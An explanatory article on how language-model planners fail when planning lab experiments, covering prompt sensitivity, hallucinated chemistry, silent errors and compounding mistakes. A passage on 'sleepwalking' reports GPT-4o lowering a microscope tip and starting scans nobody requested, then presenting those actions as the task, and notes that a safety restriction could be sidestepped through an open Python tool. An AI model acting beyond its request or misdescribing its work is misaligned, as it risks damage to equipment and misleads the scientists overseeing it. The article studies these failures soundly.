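# How language models fail when they plan laboratory experiments

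## What does a language model do when it plans laboratory work?

A language model is a program that continues text. It has learned from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow which, and this lets it answer questions, write computer code and draft instructions. Since 2023, research groups have used language models to plan laboratory experiments. A scientist types a request in ordinary language, and the model, called a planner in this role, turns it into an ordered set of steps for people or machines to carry out.

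A language model that plans experiments makes mistakes that a broken instrument does not. Its plan may change because the scientist worded the same request differently. An error in an early step may carry into every step that depends on it. The model may state false chemistry, such as a reaction that does not occur or a property that the substance lacks. Its safety advice may dwell on a minor danger and leave out a serious one. All of these mistakes can occur even when a user with no bad intentions asks for a beginner's exercise with water and food colouring.

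### From a sentence to a reading

Serial dilution weakens a solution in steps, by the same factor each time, with each step starting from the liquid made in the previous one. Opentrons, which makes pipetting robots, uses it to teach beginners how to program them. The tutorial fills a plate of 96 small wells, twelve to a row, but six wells are enough to show the whole process. Suppose a scientist types, "Make a six-step twofold dilution of the blue dye and read it on the plate reader." A plate reader shines light through each well and measures how much the liquid absorbs.

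The planner first has to interpret the sentence, which is ambiguous. "Six-step" could mean six diluted wells, or five diluted wells and one of undiluted dye. If the scientist had written "1:2", the ambiguity would be worse, since some chemists mean one part dye in two parts of mixture and others mean one part dye to two parts water. A good planner would ask about these ambiguities. Prompt sensitivity is a different fault, in which the planner's behaviour changes with the wording or format although the task stays the same. "Dilute the dye twofold, six times over" and "prepare six successive twofold dilutions" mean the same thing to a chemist and ought to produce the same plan, but they may not. Ramos, Collison and White (2024), in *A Review of Large Language Models and Autonomous Agents in Chemistry*, warn that small changes in wording can lead to significantly different outputs.

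The planner then writes a protocol, the procedure of the experiment with its materials, amounts, conditions and order of steps. With the tutorial's volumes, a sound one would run like this:

1. Put 100 microlitres of water into each of six wells, and into a seventh as a blank.
2. Add 100 microlitres of dye solution to well 1 and mix.
3. Move 100 microlitres from well 1 to well 2 and mix. Repeat from well to well as far as well 6.
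4. Remove 100 microlitres from well 6 and discard it.
5. Measure the absorbance of all seven wells at 630 nanometres and subtract the blank.

Well 1 ends at half the strength of the original dye and well 6 at one sixty-fourth.

The scientist never mentioned 630 nanometres, so the planner has to recall that the common blue food dye absorbs most strongly near that wavelength, and it can hallucinate the value. A plan that gives 450 instead would read just as fluently, but the dye absorbs so little there that the plate would look nearly empty. Errors can also propagate from step 3, because a first transfer that falls short leaves every later well too weak. The planner usually includes safety advice with the protocol. Food dye in water is about as harmless as laboratory materials get, and an injury is more likely to come from putting a hand on the robot's deck while the pipette is moving. A plan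 with a paragraph on the dye's toxicity and nothing about the moving arm focuses on the wrong hazard, which matters little here but would matter a great deal if the liquid were a strong acid.

The protocol must then be converted into machine commands. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) lists what device code must specify, including the deck layout, the assignment of samples to wells, the timing and the manufacturer's own commands. In the Opentrons tutorial, one line of code puts water into every well of the plate, and the robot carries it out as nearly 200 separate actions. The full program's dozen or so lines produce about 1,000 steps, which take half an hour with a single-channel pipette. A person who reviews those lines does not see each step written out, and a wrong volume in one line repeats across the plate.

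Research groups disagree about how much of this translation to leave to the model. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) argues that a fixed, rule-based step should sit between the model and the device, because a single model cannot guarantee commands that will run. In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) convert the protocol into a vocabulary of 26 standard actions before generating any device code. In their blue-dye example, an instruction to add 100 microlitres to every occupied well becomes 17 separate transfers, one for each well. If no available device can perform an action, their system leaves it to a person.

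After the liquid has been transferred, the plate reader returns seven numbers, which the planner or the scientist has to interpret. With the blank subtracted, each number should be about half the one before it. If the strongest wells are too dark for the instrument, the readings at the top of the series flatten, and the right conclusion is that the dye was too concentrated for the reader. A planner that instead reports wells 1 and 2 as equally strong has made an inference error, even though the liquid was transferred correctly.

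### Agents, tools and self-driving laboratories

Unlike a planner that hands over its protocol and stops, an agent can react to a flattened series. It is a language model running in a loop in which it reasons, calls a tool or an instrument, reads the result and continues. The model only produces text. In a tool call, it writes the name of a tool and the tool's input in an agreed format. The writing pauses while an ordinary program runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text to continue from. For the dilution, one tool call might look up the wavelength, another start the robot and another fetch the readings. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, stress that an agent is therefore more than its model. The interface, stored state and permissions also shape its behaviour, so a result from one set-up may not carry over to another that uses the same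 model.

The approach dates from 2023, when Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues described Coscientist in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*. In this system, OpenAI's GPT-4 planned the work and could search the web, run Python code, search the instruments' documentation and run experiments. In the main demonstration, the researchers gave Coscientist stock solutions and asked for two standard reactions that join carbon atoms. It looked up the conditions, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. The program used the wrong name for one of the heater–shaker's functions, but Coscientist found the right name in the documentation and corrected it. Chemical analysis showed the expected product of both reactions. People carried the plates between machines. In a simpler task, Coscientist had to use plate-reader data to work out which wells held red, yellow and blue liquid.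 It reached the right answer only after a prompt to think about how colours absorb light.

ChemCrow appeared as a preprint in the same year. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which gives GPT-4 a set of 18 tools for tasks such as searching the literature, planning a synthesis and checking safety. ChemCrow planned the syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts and ran them on RoboRXN, IBM's remotely operated synthesis robot. All four syntheses produced the intended compound. The researchers add that a person with access to the same tools would probably have got the same result. The model's contribution was to choose the tools and the order in which to use them.

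A validator is a program, a simulator, a second model or a person that checks a plan or a result against stated requirements. The RoboRXN platform acted as a validator when it rejected some of ChemCrow's procedures with messages such as "not enough solvent", and the agent revised the amounts until the platform accepted them. In *PRISM* (2026), other language models do part of the checking, and one of them criticises the planner's draft before a validator examines it.

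In one form of self-driving laboratory, an agent also chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. Software other than a language model can make that choice. A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes inorganic materials around the clock, drew on databases, text-mined recipes and machine-learning methods that select the next trial. Language models have since made such laboratories easier to instruct. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes conference visitors typing plain-language requests into the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks's system and watching the robots work on experiments that afternoon.

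Agents have begun to run serial dilutions. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, previewed a common interface between agents and instruments. Anthropic reported that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had used the interface to run dilution experiments about three times faster than before, with an agent directing a liquid handler, a plate reader and a robotic arm. A second-hand account, noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, adds that the first plate saturated, and that the agent discarded it and repeated the series from half the original top concentration. If that is accurate, the agent correctly inferred from the flattened series that the top concentration was too high.

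### A plan can run and still be wrong

People judge a plan by whether it reads well, whether the equipment can carry it out, and whether it is scientifically right. These three standards are easy to confuse.

Fluency is poor evidence that an answer is correct, and language models are poor at telling fluent answers from correct ones. Bran and colleagues compared ChemCrow with plain GPT-4 on 14 tasks and had both a panel of chemists and a second language model grade the answers. The chemists preferred ChemCrow, mostly because its chemistry was more accurate. The model rated plain GPT-4 higher, though its smoother, seemingly more complete answers contained errors that were visible on close inspection. ChemCrow's own developers ran the comparison, with four evaluators per task, so the size of the gap deserves little weight. But noise alone does not easily explain why the two kinds of grader disagreed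 about which system was better.

An executable plan is one that the laboratory's equipment can carry out as written, but it can still produce wrong measurements. If step 4 is deleted from the dilution, every remaining command is valid and the simulator reports no error. The row still fades from dark to pale as it should, but well 6 now holds 200 microlitres where the others hold 100. The light passes through the liquid from top to bottom, so twice the depth roughly doubles the absorbance, and well 6 gives about the same reading as well 5. A scientist might reasonably conclude that the instrument had reached its lower limit. The Opentrons tutorial has no such step and needs none, because its product is a colour gradient to look at. A planner that copied the tutorial's code for a quantitative measurement would leave out a step that the measurement needs.

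This is a silent error, meaning that nothing flags it and work continues on a false basis. Li and colleagues describe the general case as "valid code that faithfully implements a scientifically invalid experiment". To test systems for it, they planted defects in sound biological protocols. They changed an incubation from 37°C to 4°C, deleted a step that a later one relied on, gave different numbers of samples in two places, or replaced "500 microlitres" with "an appropriate amount". They chose changes that would seem plausible to someone reading the line on its own, and only the vague amount is likely to stop a machine.

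The meaning of a claimed success therefore depends on the standard used to judge it. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) reports that its agent generated a successful protocol at the first attempt 97% of the time in tests on three simulated laboratories. This is good evidence that the agent can use the laboratories' software, but weak evidence about how real samples would have behaved.

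### Cognitive failures and physical ones

The four failures are cognitive in the sense that they involve interpreting a request, recalling facts, drawing inferences from results or choosing what deserves attention. The term describes behaviour, meaning what the system produces from a given input, and does not imply that a language model has a mind. Equipment faults, such as a jammed pipette or a worn sensor, are not cognitive failures, however much damage they do.

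A physical fault can lead to a cognitive one. Anthropic reports that researchers at the drug company Genentech had to guide Claude to recognise errors from foaming in a protein sample as physical failures, because it was treating them as software bugs. The foaming was a physical problem and not the planner's fault, but the wrong diagnosis was a cognitive failure.

Physical breakdowns are usually easy to notice. When a rack jams or a sample spills at A-Lab, the robots stop and a graduate student gets an alert. In one exception, Coscientist wrote valid code for a chemical analysis at a remote laboratory and the code ran, but the instrument injected an air bubble along with the sample. Boiko and colleagues noticed the problem in the results and concluded that such laboratories need automated quality control.

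Mistakes in a laboratory are also harder to repair than mistakes in text. A writer can delete a false sentence, and a programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file. Zhu and Cai point out that physical work has no general way to undo a step, since materials spill, wear out and react. Nobody can take the dye back out of the wrong well. A second attempt in that well starts from a different liquid, and a clean attempt uses up fresh material. That loss is trivial with food colouring, but if the mistake uses up the last of a patient's tissue sample, the experiment can't be repeated.

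A wrong result may also look normal. A sensor can return a believable number after its calibration has failed, as Zhu and Cai note, and in a self-driving laboratory that number helps choose the next experiment. Even when the machines work, a wrong interpretation of the results can go unnoticed. In 2023 the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. In January 2026 the team published a correction that revised its claims about both novelty and synthesis.

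## How much does the wording of a request change what the planner does?

If two requests for the same blue-dye dilution produce different protocols, the cause may be the wording, a detail that only one request included, or variation between runs. The planner might give different answers even to an identical request. The distinction matters because a user can supply a missing detail and a laboratory can repeat a run, but nobody can anticipate every way a colleague might phrase a request.

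### Rewording, added information and chance

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word from all the text before it, so any change in the request shifts those probabilities, even when a chemist would see no difference in meaning. Most of these shifts have no practical effect, but occasionally one changes the plan, for instance from six diluted wells to five.

Adding information to a request is different from rewording it. "Dilute the dye twofold, six times over, and discard 100 microlitres from the last well" gives the planner a step that the shorter request left it to work out. If a planner does better with the longer request, that shows it can follow instructions, but not whether it is sensitive to wording.

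The same request can produce different answers because the model usually draws each next word at random according to the probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the model should always take the most likely word, though commercial services can still return different answers to identical requests. These differences can grow more in agents, since one different tool call changes everything the model reads afterwards. *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* (2026) cites two experiments that suggest how large the variation can be in scientific work. Cissé and colleagues ran five models 20 times each on an optimisation problem and found that a single run could score less than half of the same model's average. Cui and Alexander made 480 attempts at one data analysis with six models, and the results varied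 considerably even under identical settings.

Variation of this size can easily be mistaken for prompt sensitivity. Suppose a researcher writes five versions of the dilution request, runs each one 20 times and counts the correct plans. Suppose also that the wording makes no difference and every version has a true success rate of 60%. The observed rates will still differ by chance. The standard deviation of a success rate *p* measured over *n* runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.6 × 0.4/20), or about 11 percentage points. The best of five such rates exceeds the worst by about 2.33 standard deviations on average. The expected gap is therefore about 25 points, with the best wording at about 73% and the worst at about 47%. A research group could publish those figures as evidence of prompt sensitivity when they were due to chance.

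A gap would have to exceed roughly 42 points for chance to produce it less than one time in twenty. Adding runs reduces the expected chance gap slowly. It is still 11 points with 100 runs per wording, and reducing it to 5 takes about 500. If the researcher runs each wording only once, there is a 91% probability that at least one will succeed and at least one will fail.

A sound test of sensitivity to wording uses several wordings, runs each one many times, and covers more than one task. To separate the effect of wording from the effect of added information, the researcher needs several paraphrases of a short request and several of a detailed one. Results from repeated runs of the same wording differ only by chance. If results differ between paraphrases of the short request by more than chance allows, the planner is sensitive to wording. The difference between the average result for the short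 requests and the average for the detailed ones shows the effect of the extra information.

### One hundred tasks on a real microscope

An atomic force microscope drags or taps a very fine tip across a surface and builds an image from the bending of the flexible arm that holds the tip. It takes skill to operate, and a careless movement can ruin the tip or the sample. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) connected language models to one of these microscopes and gave them a set of 100 tasks called AFMBench. The easier tasks include setting the image width to 200 nanometres and withdrawing the tip. A harder one is to take an image with specified settings and then find the height of its highest point.

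The system, AILA, has a planner that passes each request to one of two agents. One agent searches the instrument's documentation for sample code, adapts it and runs it on the microscope. The other analyses the images. Each model attempted every task three times at a temperature of zero, and researchers checked the microscope's software and the logs by hand. A correct answer earned one mark and a partly correct answer half a mark. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

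| Model | Average score | Wrong trials | Most common errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 29% | Faulty code (21.7%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.7% | 51.6% | Task sent to the wrong agent (28.3%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.3% | 60.6% | Faulty code (32%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.8% | 66.6% | Faulty code (32%), wrong agent (27.3%) |

The score and the share of wrong trials do not add up to 100% because some trials earned half marks. GPT-4o scored 88.3% on tasks that needed only the documentation, but 23.3% on tasks that also needed image analysis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had led the other models in earlier tests of materials-science questions, but that knowledge evidently did not help it choose the right agent here, and it scored well below GPT-4o.

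GPT-4o's errors other than faulty code matter for the question of wording. Mandal and colleagues report that it failed to follow the instruction in 5.7% of trials, chose the wrong agent in 1.3% and chose the wrong tool in 0.3%. Together with faulty code, these errors add up to the stated total of 29%. In the group's preprint, *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025), the figure for failures to follow instructions was 15%, which brings the sum of the categories to more than 38%, even though the stated total is also 29%. The published figure is the one to use, and it is little more than a third of the preprint's.

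Some of the smaller comparisons are weaker than presented. On ten of the tasks, with three trials each, GPT-4o scored 70% when two agents divided the work and 58% when a single agent held all the tools. Mandal and colleagues conclude that multi-agent systems significantly outperform single-agent ones. But with 30 trials per setup, the standard error of the difference is about 12 points, so chance could easily account for the gap. Claude scored 43% with one software framework and 37% with another, also on ten tasks, and they treat those results as much the same, which is the safer reading of both comparisons.

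### Five prompts for one experiment

Mandal and colleagues tested the effect of wording directly by giving GPT-4o one of their most demanding tasks, worded five ways. The task was to measure the friction on graphite while pressing the tip down progressively harder. A voltage called the setpoint controls the pressure. The supplement to their preprint gives each prompt in full, with a single result for each.

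Some of the prompts contained the phrases "NEED HELP" and "FINAL ANSWER", which AILA's software searches for in agents' messages. An agent writes "NEED HELP" to hand the task to another agent and "FINAL ANSWER" to end the session.

| Prompt | Setpoints requested | The two phrases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.2 to 1.2 V in steps of 0.2 | In capitals | Complete |
| Broken into numbered steps | 0.4 to 3 V in steps of 0.4 | In capitals | Complete |
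| Concise | 0.2 to 1.2 V in steps of 0.4 | Absent | Wrong experiment |
| Detailed | 0.2 to 1.2 V in steps of 0.2 | Absent | Partly complete |
| Detailed | 0.2 to 1.2 V in steps of 0.2 | In lower case | Partly complete |

Mandal and colleagues conclude that more elaborate prompts consistently made GPT-4o more reliable, but the capitalised phrases alone could explain every result in the table at least as well. Both prompts with those phrases succeeded, and all three without them failed, including two that were as detailed as the best prompt.

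The concise prompt is a poor test of wording because it changes the content of the request. Besides lacking the phrases, it leaves out the instructions to scan at each setpoint, open the latest file and calculate the friction. It also asks for a different series of voltages, which does not work because rising from 0.2 volts in steps of 0.4 gives 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, skipping 1.2. A careful human assistant would have asked about this. The numbered version has a similar flaw at its upper end, but GPT-4o completed it anyway.

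Only one comparison in the set comes close to pure rewording. The first and last prompts in the table differ only in the capitalization of the two phrases, and only the first led to a complete experiment. Even here, the language model may not be at fault. If the lower-case request led GPT-4o to write "need help" in lower case, software that looks for the capitals would miss it and never start the second agent. The recorded outcome, that the system did not invoke the agent, is consistent with this explanation. For the scientist, this is still prompt sensitivity, but a programmer could probably fix it by making the search ignore capitals, without changing the model.

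Chance is also a possible explanation, since the supplement reports no repeat runs. A temperature of zero makes it less likely but does not rule it out. The five results therefore cannot show how much of the benefit of detail came from the missing information. Measuring that would require short and detailed prompts with the same voltages and the same two phrases, each paraphrased several ways and run many times.

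### Naming the chemicals or naming the product

Evidence about missing information is clearer in atomic layer deposition, which grows very thin films. The reactor exposes a surface to one gas, flushes it out, then admits a second gas, and each cycle adds a layer of roughly constant thickness. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) reviews tests of language models for this work, including one in which nine models had to turn requests into commands for a particular reactor. Some requests named the chemicals, as in "Grow ten cycles of TMA/water" (TMA is trimethylaluminium), so the model only had to find which gas lines held them. Others named only the product, as in "Grow ten cycles of alumina", so the model also had to work out which chemicals to use.

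The models averaged 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the request named the chemicals, and 0.82 when it named only the product. GPT-4o fell from 1.0 to 0.72. The newer o3 and GPT-5, which work through intermediate steps before answering, fell only from 1.0 to 0.96 and 0.93 respectively, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.96 to 0.78. The models did worse on processes that are rare in the literature and on chemically counterintuitive ones, such as growing a pure metal with a gas that normally oxidises.

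The two example requests differ by a few letters, but more importantly in what the model has to know. GPT-4o lost more than a quarter of its score when it had to supply the chemistry itself, though the size of the drop is only a rough guide because the scores come from separate sets of requests. GPT-4o was also the model in the five-prompt microscope test, so missing information, and not just phrasing, probably explains much of any advantage that detailed prompts had there.

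The same technique illustrates variation between runs. In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, Yanguas-Gil (2026) asked agents built on o3 and GPT-5 to find the shortest gas pulses that would still deposit a full layer in each cycle. The reactor was simulated, so the right answer was known. He tested five processes from two starting guesses, 0.2 and 2 seconds, with ten runs for every combination. The agent reported success in all but one run.

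The answers behind those reports varied considerably with the starting guess. When o3 started from the 0.2-second guess for a slow process, it settled on a first-gas pulse of 3.2 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1 second between runs of the same prompt. When it started from the 2-second guess, it settled on 5.3 seconds. With ten runs from each guess, the difference is about five times its standard error, too large to attribute to chance. The simulated process was identical in both cases, so a better starting guess should have shortened the search without changing the result. When GPT-5 started from the 0.2-second guess, its settings gave only 86% of the full growth per cycle on average, so a film grown with them would be too thin.

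Yanguas-Gil's result concerns the starting guess, which is data rather than phrasing, so it does not measure prompt sensitivity. But Yanguas-Gil needed repeated runs to tell a real influence from noise, and a test of paraphrases needs them too. Such a test also needs to examine the plan itself, because a count of self-reported successes in those runs would have shown almost perfect consistency.

In his review, Yanguas-Gil lists robustness to small changes in phrasing as a challenge the field has yet to understand. He is developing tools that would expand existing materials-science benchmarks to test this robustness.

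### Paraphrase tests outside the laboratory

Direct tests of paraphrasing are easier to find in other fields, but even there they have gaps. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that most robustness studies of agents vary parts of the system, such as the prompt template or command format, and don't change the wording of the user's request. Its own tests cover 29 types of paraphrase.

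*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that most models recovered well when a tool failed, timed out or returned garbled data, but that their response to reworded instructions varied widely between model families and between benchmarks. Rewording did less damage in τ-bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests with a fixed set of tools, because even a misread instruction could lead to only a few valid sequences of actions. On more open tasks, the same misreading could cause a wider range of errors. If this carries over to laboratories, an agent that chooses from a short list of reactor commands should tolerate rewording better than one that writes its own Python for a microscope. The disturbances in these tests were fairly mild, however, so the high scores for recovering from faults may overstate how robust the models are.

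In a small pilot, *Read and Ignore* (2026) tested how much wording affects agents placed in simulated public-service settings without a set task. It compared the original prompts with rewordings that had the same meaning, using ten runs per wording. In an education scenario, Qwen2.5-7B stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt. That rate fell to 0% with one rewording and rose to 100% with another. Chance alone would typically produce a spread of about 27 percentage points across three sets of ten runs, rather than 100. The models' broad behaviour stayed the same, though. Under every wording, Qwen2.5-7B wrote no file and kept rereading its material, while Llama-3.1-8B kept producing documents and never stopped by itself.

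Both models are small and date from 2024, and an agent without a set task has unusual freedom, so the numbers can't be assumed to hold for a current model asked to write a specific protocol. The pattern is still informative, because a benchmark that recorded only the general type of outcome would have rated these agents as stable, even though whether they asked for instructions depended on the phrasing.

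### When the planner disregards the request

A planner that produced the same plan whatever the user typed would pass every paraphrase test, so a fair test also needs pairs of requests that differ in a word that matters. If the scientist changes "twofold" to "threefold" in the dye dilution, each transfer should fall from 100 microlitres to 50. A planner that still transfers 100 has failed, as has one that changes its plan because of a harmless synonym.

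Mandal and colleagues observed a failure of this kind and called it sleepwalking. The agent takes actions that nobody requested, possibly working from memory instead of from the instructions. In the clearest case, they asked GPT-4o to change the cantilever in the microscope's software. It made the change, then found and ran the code for lowering the tip to the sample, and started a scan. Its final message listed all of these actions as if they had been the task. When they asked for an image and a friction value, GPT-4o again did more than requested. Other models did the same.

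The graders marked a trial as wrong if it contained unrequested steps, even if it also produced the right result. GPT-4o had instruction failures in 17 of 300 trials (5.7%). Some of those trials may not have involved dangerous movements, but even this modest rate is concerning because a single bad approach can break the instrument's tip.

The log suggests a more specific cause than memory. AILA's permanent instructions to the microscope agent, which Mandal and colleagues print in the preprint's supplement, include a procedure for capturing an image: set the parameters, bring the tip down "if directed to do so", then scan. GPT-4o carried out its extra actions in the same order. It may have treated a request to change one setting as the start of that procedure and missed the condition on bringing the tip down. If so, the fault lies partly in how the permanent instructions and the user's request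 combine. Rewriting the procedure would be an easy way to test this.

As a safeguard, the group divided the microscope's operations into general ones and critical ones, such as factory calibration and laser alignment, where a small coding error could seriously damage the instrument. AILA's agents could not look up the documentation for critical operations, and only trained people were to perform them. Another rule allowed the system to write new code for image analysis but not to install software.

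This protection is narrow. Controlling the tip counts as a general operation, so the restriction would not have stopped the unrequested approach. The restriction also works mainly by withholding information. The tool that runs the agent's code accepts any Python, so an agent that wrote a working calibration command without the documentation could presumably still run it. Testing was also limited. Mandal and colleagues report that AILA failed, as intended, when a user told it to install outside Python libraries, which tests the software rule but provides no evidence about calibration or tip movements. They considered having a person approve risky actions but did not build this in, reasoning that waiting for approval would slow down an autonomous system.

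### Templates, structured commands and questions

A fixed template replaces the free sentence with a form. For the dilution, it might have boxes for the dye, the dilution factor, the number of diluted wells and the volume. Users then cannot vary the phrasing, and an empty box reveals missing information before the planner starts. But every request then depends on the template's own wording. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) found, across 132,000 variations on general tasks, that prompts with better average performance were also less affected by changes of style, so a laboratory that picks its template for accuracy may get stability as well. Part of that pattern could be a ceiling effect, since a prompt that already succeeds 95% of the time has little room to vary.

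For laboratory planners, the evidence on templates is indirect. Mandal and colleagues used a consistent prompt style in their experiments as a precaution, but did not test whether it helped. PRISM's developers compared constrained prompts with open-ended ones, and LabSafety Bench, a test of laboratory safety knowledge, tried eight prompting strategies. Both comparisons change how much guidance the model receives, so neither isolates the effect of phrasing.

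Structured commands restrict what the planner may send to the instrument. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) proposes a control layer that checks the values in each command and rejects invalid ones, however the prompt is phrased. AILA's agents, by contrast, had a written instruction not to compose new code for the microscope, and the reliability of that kind of safeguard depends on how the model responds to wording. The τ-bench results favour structured commands. The near-perfect scores in atomic layer deposition when the request named the chemicals also favour them, because those models worked with a small set of reactor functions, but neither result comes from rewording laboratory requests.

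A check on values also cannot detect whether the model misunderstood the request. It would accept a reading at 450 nanometres for the blue dye, because the plate reader can measure at that wavelength. The fixed rules that produce the standard actions in Li and colleagues' system have the same limit. They always give the same output for the same input, but software must first interpret the sentence, and two phrasings that it interprets differently will produce different sets of standard actions.

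Li and colleagues designed their system to let a person resolve an ambiguous request when the available evidence cannot, instead of making an assumption. The 500 vague instructions among their 2,000 test protocols would be good for measuring whether a planner asks or guesses. However, the planted defects deliberately change a protocol's meaning rather than its wording, so repairing them does not show that a planner would respond consistently to a reworded request with the same meaning.

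Yanguas-Gil argues that tests of agents connected to instruments should cover whether they ask for clarification. Such a test has to include complete requests as well as incomplete ones, because a planner that asked for clarification every time would never guess wrongly but would be useless. It also has to repeat each request in several wordings, because a model's readiness to ask can depend on phrasing. Qwen2.5-7B went from never stating that it needed an instruction to always stating it when the wording changed. The concise microscope prompt, whose steps never reach 1.2 volts, would make a good test item.

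## How do small errors build up over a long protocol?

A planner can interpret a request correctly and still spoil the experiment later, because one wrong step may make the result useless. The blue-dye dilution has few steps where this could happen, but a synthesis that involves weighing, heating, filtering and purification may take 30 operations or more. A planner that seems dependable on each operation may rarely complete them all without a mistake.

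### The arithmetic

Suppose the planner gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps succeed or fail independently, and a single mistake ruins the experiment. The probability of getting all *n* steps right is then *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 6 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 21% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 94% | 74% | 37% | 69 steps |
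| 99.9% | 99.4% | 97% | 90% | 693 steps |

The last column comes from a formula that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive from the same assumptions in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The success rate falls to *s* at a length of ln *s* / ln *p* steps. They see this as grounds for optimism, because an improvement from 95% to 99% looks minor on a test of single steps but lets the planner complete protocols about five times as long at the same success rate.

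By the same formula, a planner needs to get 99.83% of steps right to have a 95% chance of completing a 30-step protocol. That is fewer than two mistakes per thousand steps, and a short test can't establish that a planner is this accurate. A planner that gets 99% of steps right has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 100 single-step questions, but it would fail about one 30-step protocol in four.

If the planner, a validator or a chemist catches and repairs a share *c* of the mistakes, the success rate per step rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*. With *p* at 95% and *c* at 80%, the rate per step is 99%, and success over 30 steps rises from 21% to 74%.

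A checker can also introduce mistakes. AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns requests into instructions for a laboratory robot, has a language model review its own protocols. According to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*, reviews without a set of guiding questions were better at finding wrong chemical amounts, but they sometimes added redundant steps that put in water. If the protocol didn't call for that water, a dilution would end up at the wrong concentration. If the checker spoils a share *f* of the correct steps, the success rate per step becomes *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*. Most of the steps it reviews are correct, so even a small *f* matters. If the checker in the example above spoils one correct step in a hundred, success over 30 steps drops from 74% to 55%.

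### One misreading, six wrong dilutions

The assumption that steps fail independently is the weakest part of this model. Suppose the scientist now wants six tenfold dilutions and asks for "1:10" steps, meaning 10 microlitres of sample in 90 of water. The planner takes the ratio to mean one part sample to ten parts water and puts 100 microlitres of water in every well. Every command runs and no well overflows, but each step dilutes the sample 11-fold instead of tenfold. After six steps the sample is 1.1⁶, or 1.77, times too dilute, which leaves it at 56% of its intended concentration.

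The plate reader may not reveal the problem either if the scientist checks only the start of the row. After each transfer, a well should hold 90 microlitres, but here it holds 100, and the deeper liquid absorbs more light. In well 1 the extra depth almost exactly offsets the weaker dye, so the reading is only 1% too high. By well 3 the reading is 17% too low.

The final error reaches 77% because the planner applies the same mistaken rule six times, and all six errors are in the same direction. If the planner had added too much water to only one well, that well and every later one would be too dilute by the same factor of 1.1. If the pipette were off by a random 10% at each step, the errors would partly cancel, and the typical error after six steps would be about 10% × √6, or 24%.

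When errors share a cause, more plans are also fully correct than the formula *p*ⁿ predicts. If a planner misreads "1:10" in 5% of its plans and does everything else correctly, each dilution step is right 95% of the time. The formula therefore predicts that 74% of plans with six dilution steps will be correct. The true figure is 95%, because all the wrong steps fall in the same few plans.

Raising the average success rate per step to the power of the number of steps can overestimate the chance of overall success when steps differ in difficulty. Take a protocol with 29 routine steps, each right 99.9% of the time, and one difficult choice, perhaps of a purification method, that the planner gets right half the time. The average success rate per step is 98.2%, which gives an estimated 59% chance of overall success. The actual chance is 49%. Perfecting the routine steps would raise it only to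 50%, but having a chemist make the difficult choice correctly would raise it to 97%. The average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where a laboratory should put a person's time.

Some mistakes do no harm, such as mixing a well of food dye and water five times instead of three. The formula for correction covers these too, with *c* as the share of mistakes that are harmless. The damage also depends on where a mistake occurs, since a bad transfer into well 6 doesn't affect any later well.

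### How an error reaches later steps

A wrong quantity carries through a protocol most easily when every later calculation uses it. If the planner thinks the original dye is twice as strong as it is, every well in the twofold series has half the strength on its label. Each reading is still half the one before it, so the series has the pattern the scientist expects. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes the same process in software that contains language models, where an invented fact passes from one component to the next without any error signal and the later components treat it as true.

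A missing step causes trouble when a later step depends on it. Suppose the planner forgets to mix well 1 after adding the dye. The robot then draws its next 100 microlitres from liquid that may be mostly dye or mostly water, depending on where the tip sits. Even though the robot performs the transfer to well 2 correctly, that well may get the wrong amount of dye because the liquid wasn't uniform. By contrast, a missing step in a reaction mechanism, the account of how bonds break and form, is a mistake in the chemistry itself.

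Two steps can also conflict even when each makes sense alone. The planner might prepare 600 microlitres of water near the start of a protocol and use 700 microlitres about twenty steps later, or put the blank in one well and subtract the reading from another. The mismatched sample numbers that Li and colleagues planted in protocols are errors of this kind, and they are easy to miss because no single line is wrong.

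Contradictions may also build up faster than *p*ⁿ suggests, because they arise between pairs of steps. Six steps form 15 pairs, 30 steps form 435, and 60 steps form 1,770. If each pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of conflicting, 98.5% of six-step protocols would be consistent, 65% of 30-step ones and only 17% of 60-step ones. With a constant failure rate per step, the 60-step figure would be the square of the 30-step figure, or 42%. Most pairs of steps are unrelated, so real protocols should do better. But a protocol in which many steps share the same few vessels has many chances for conflict.

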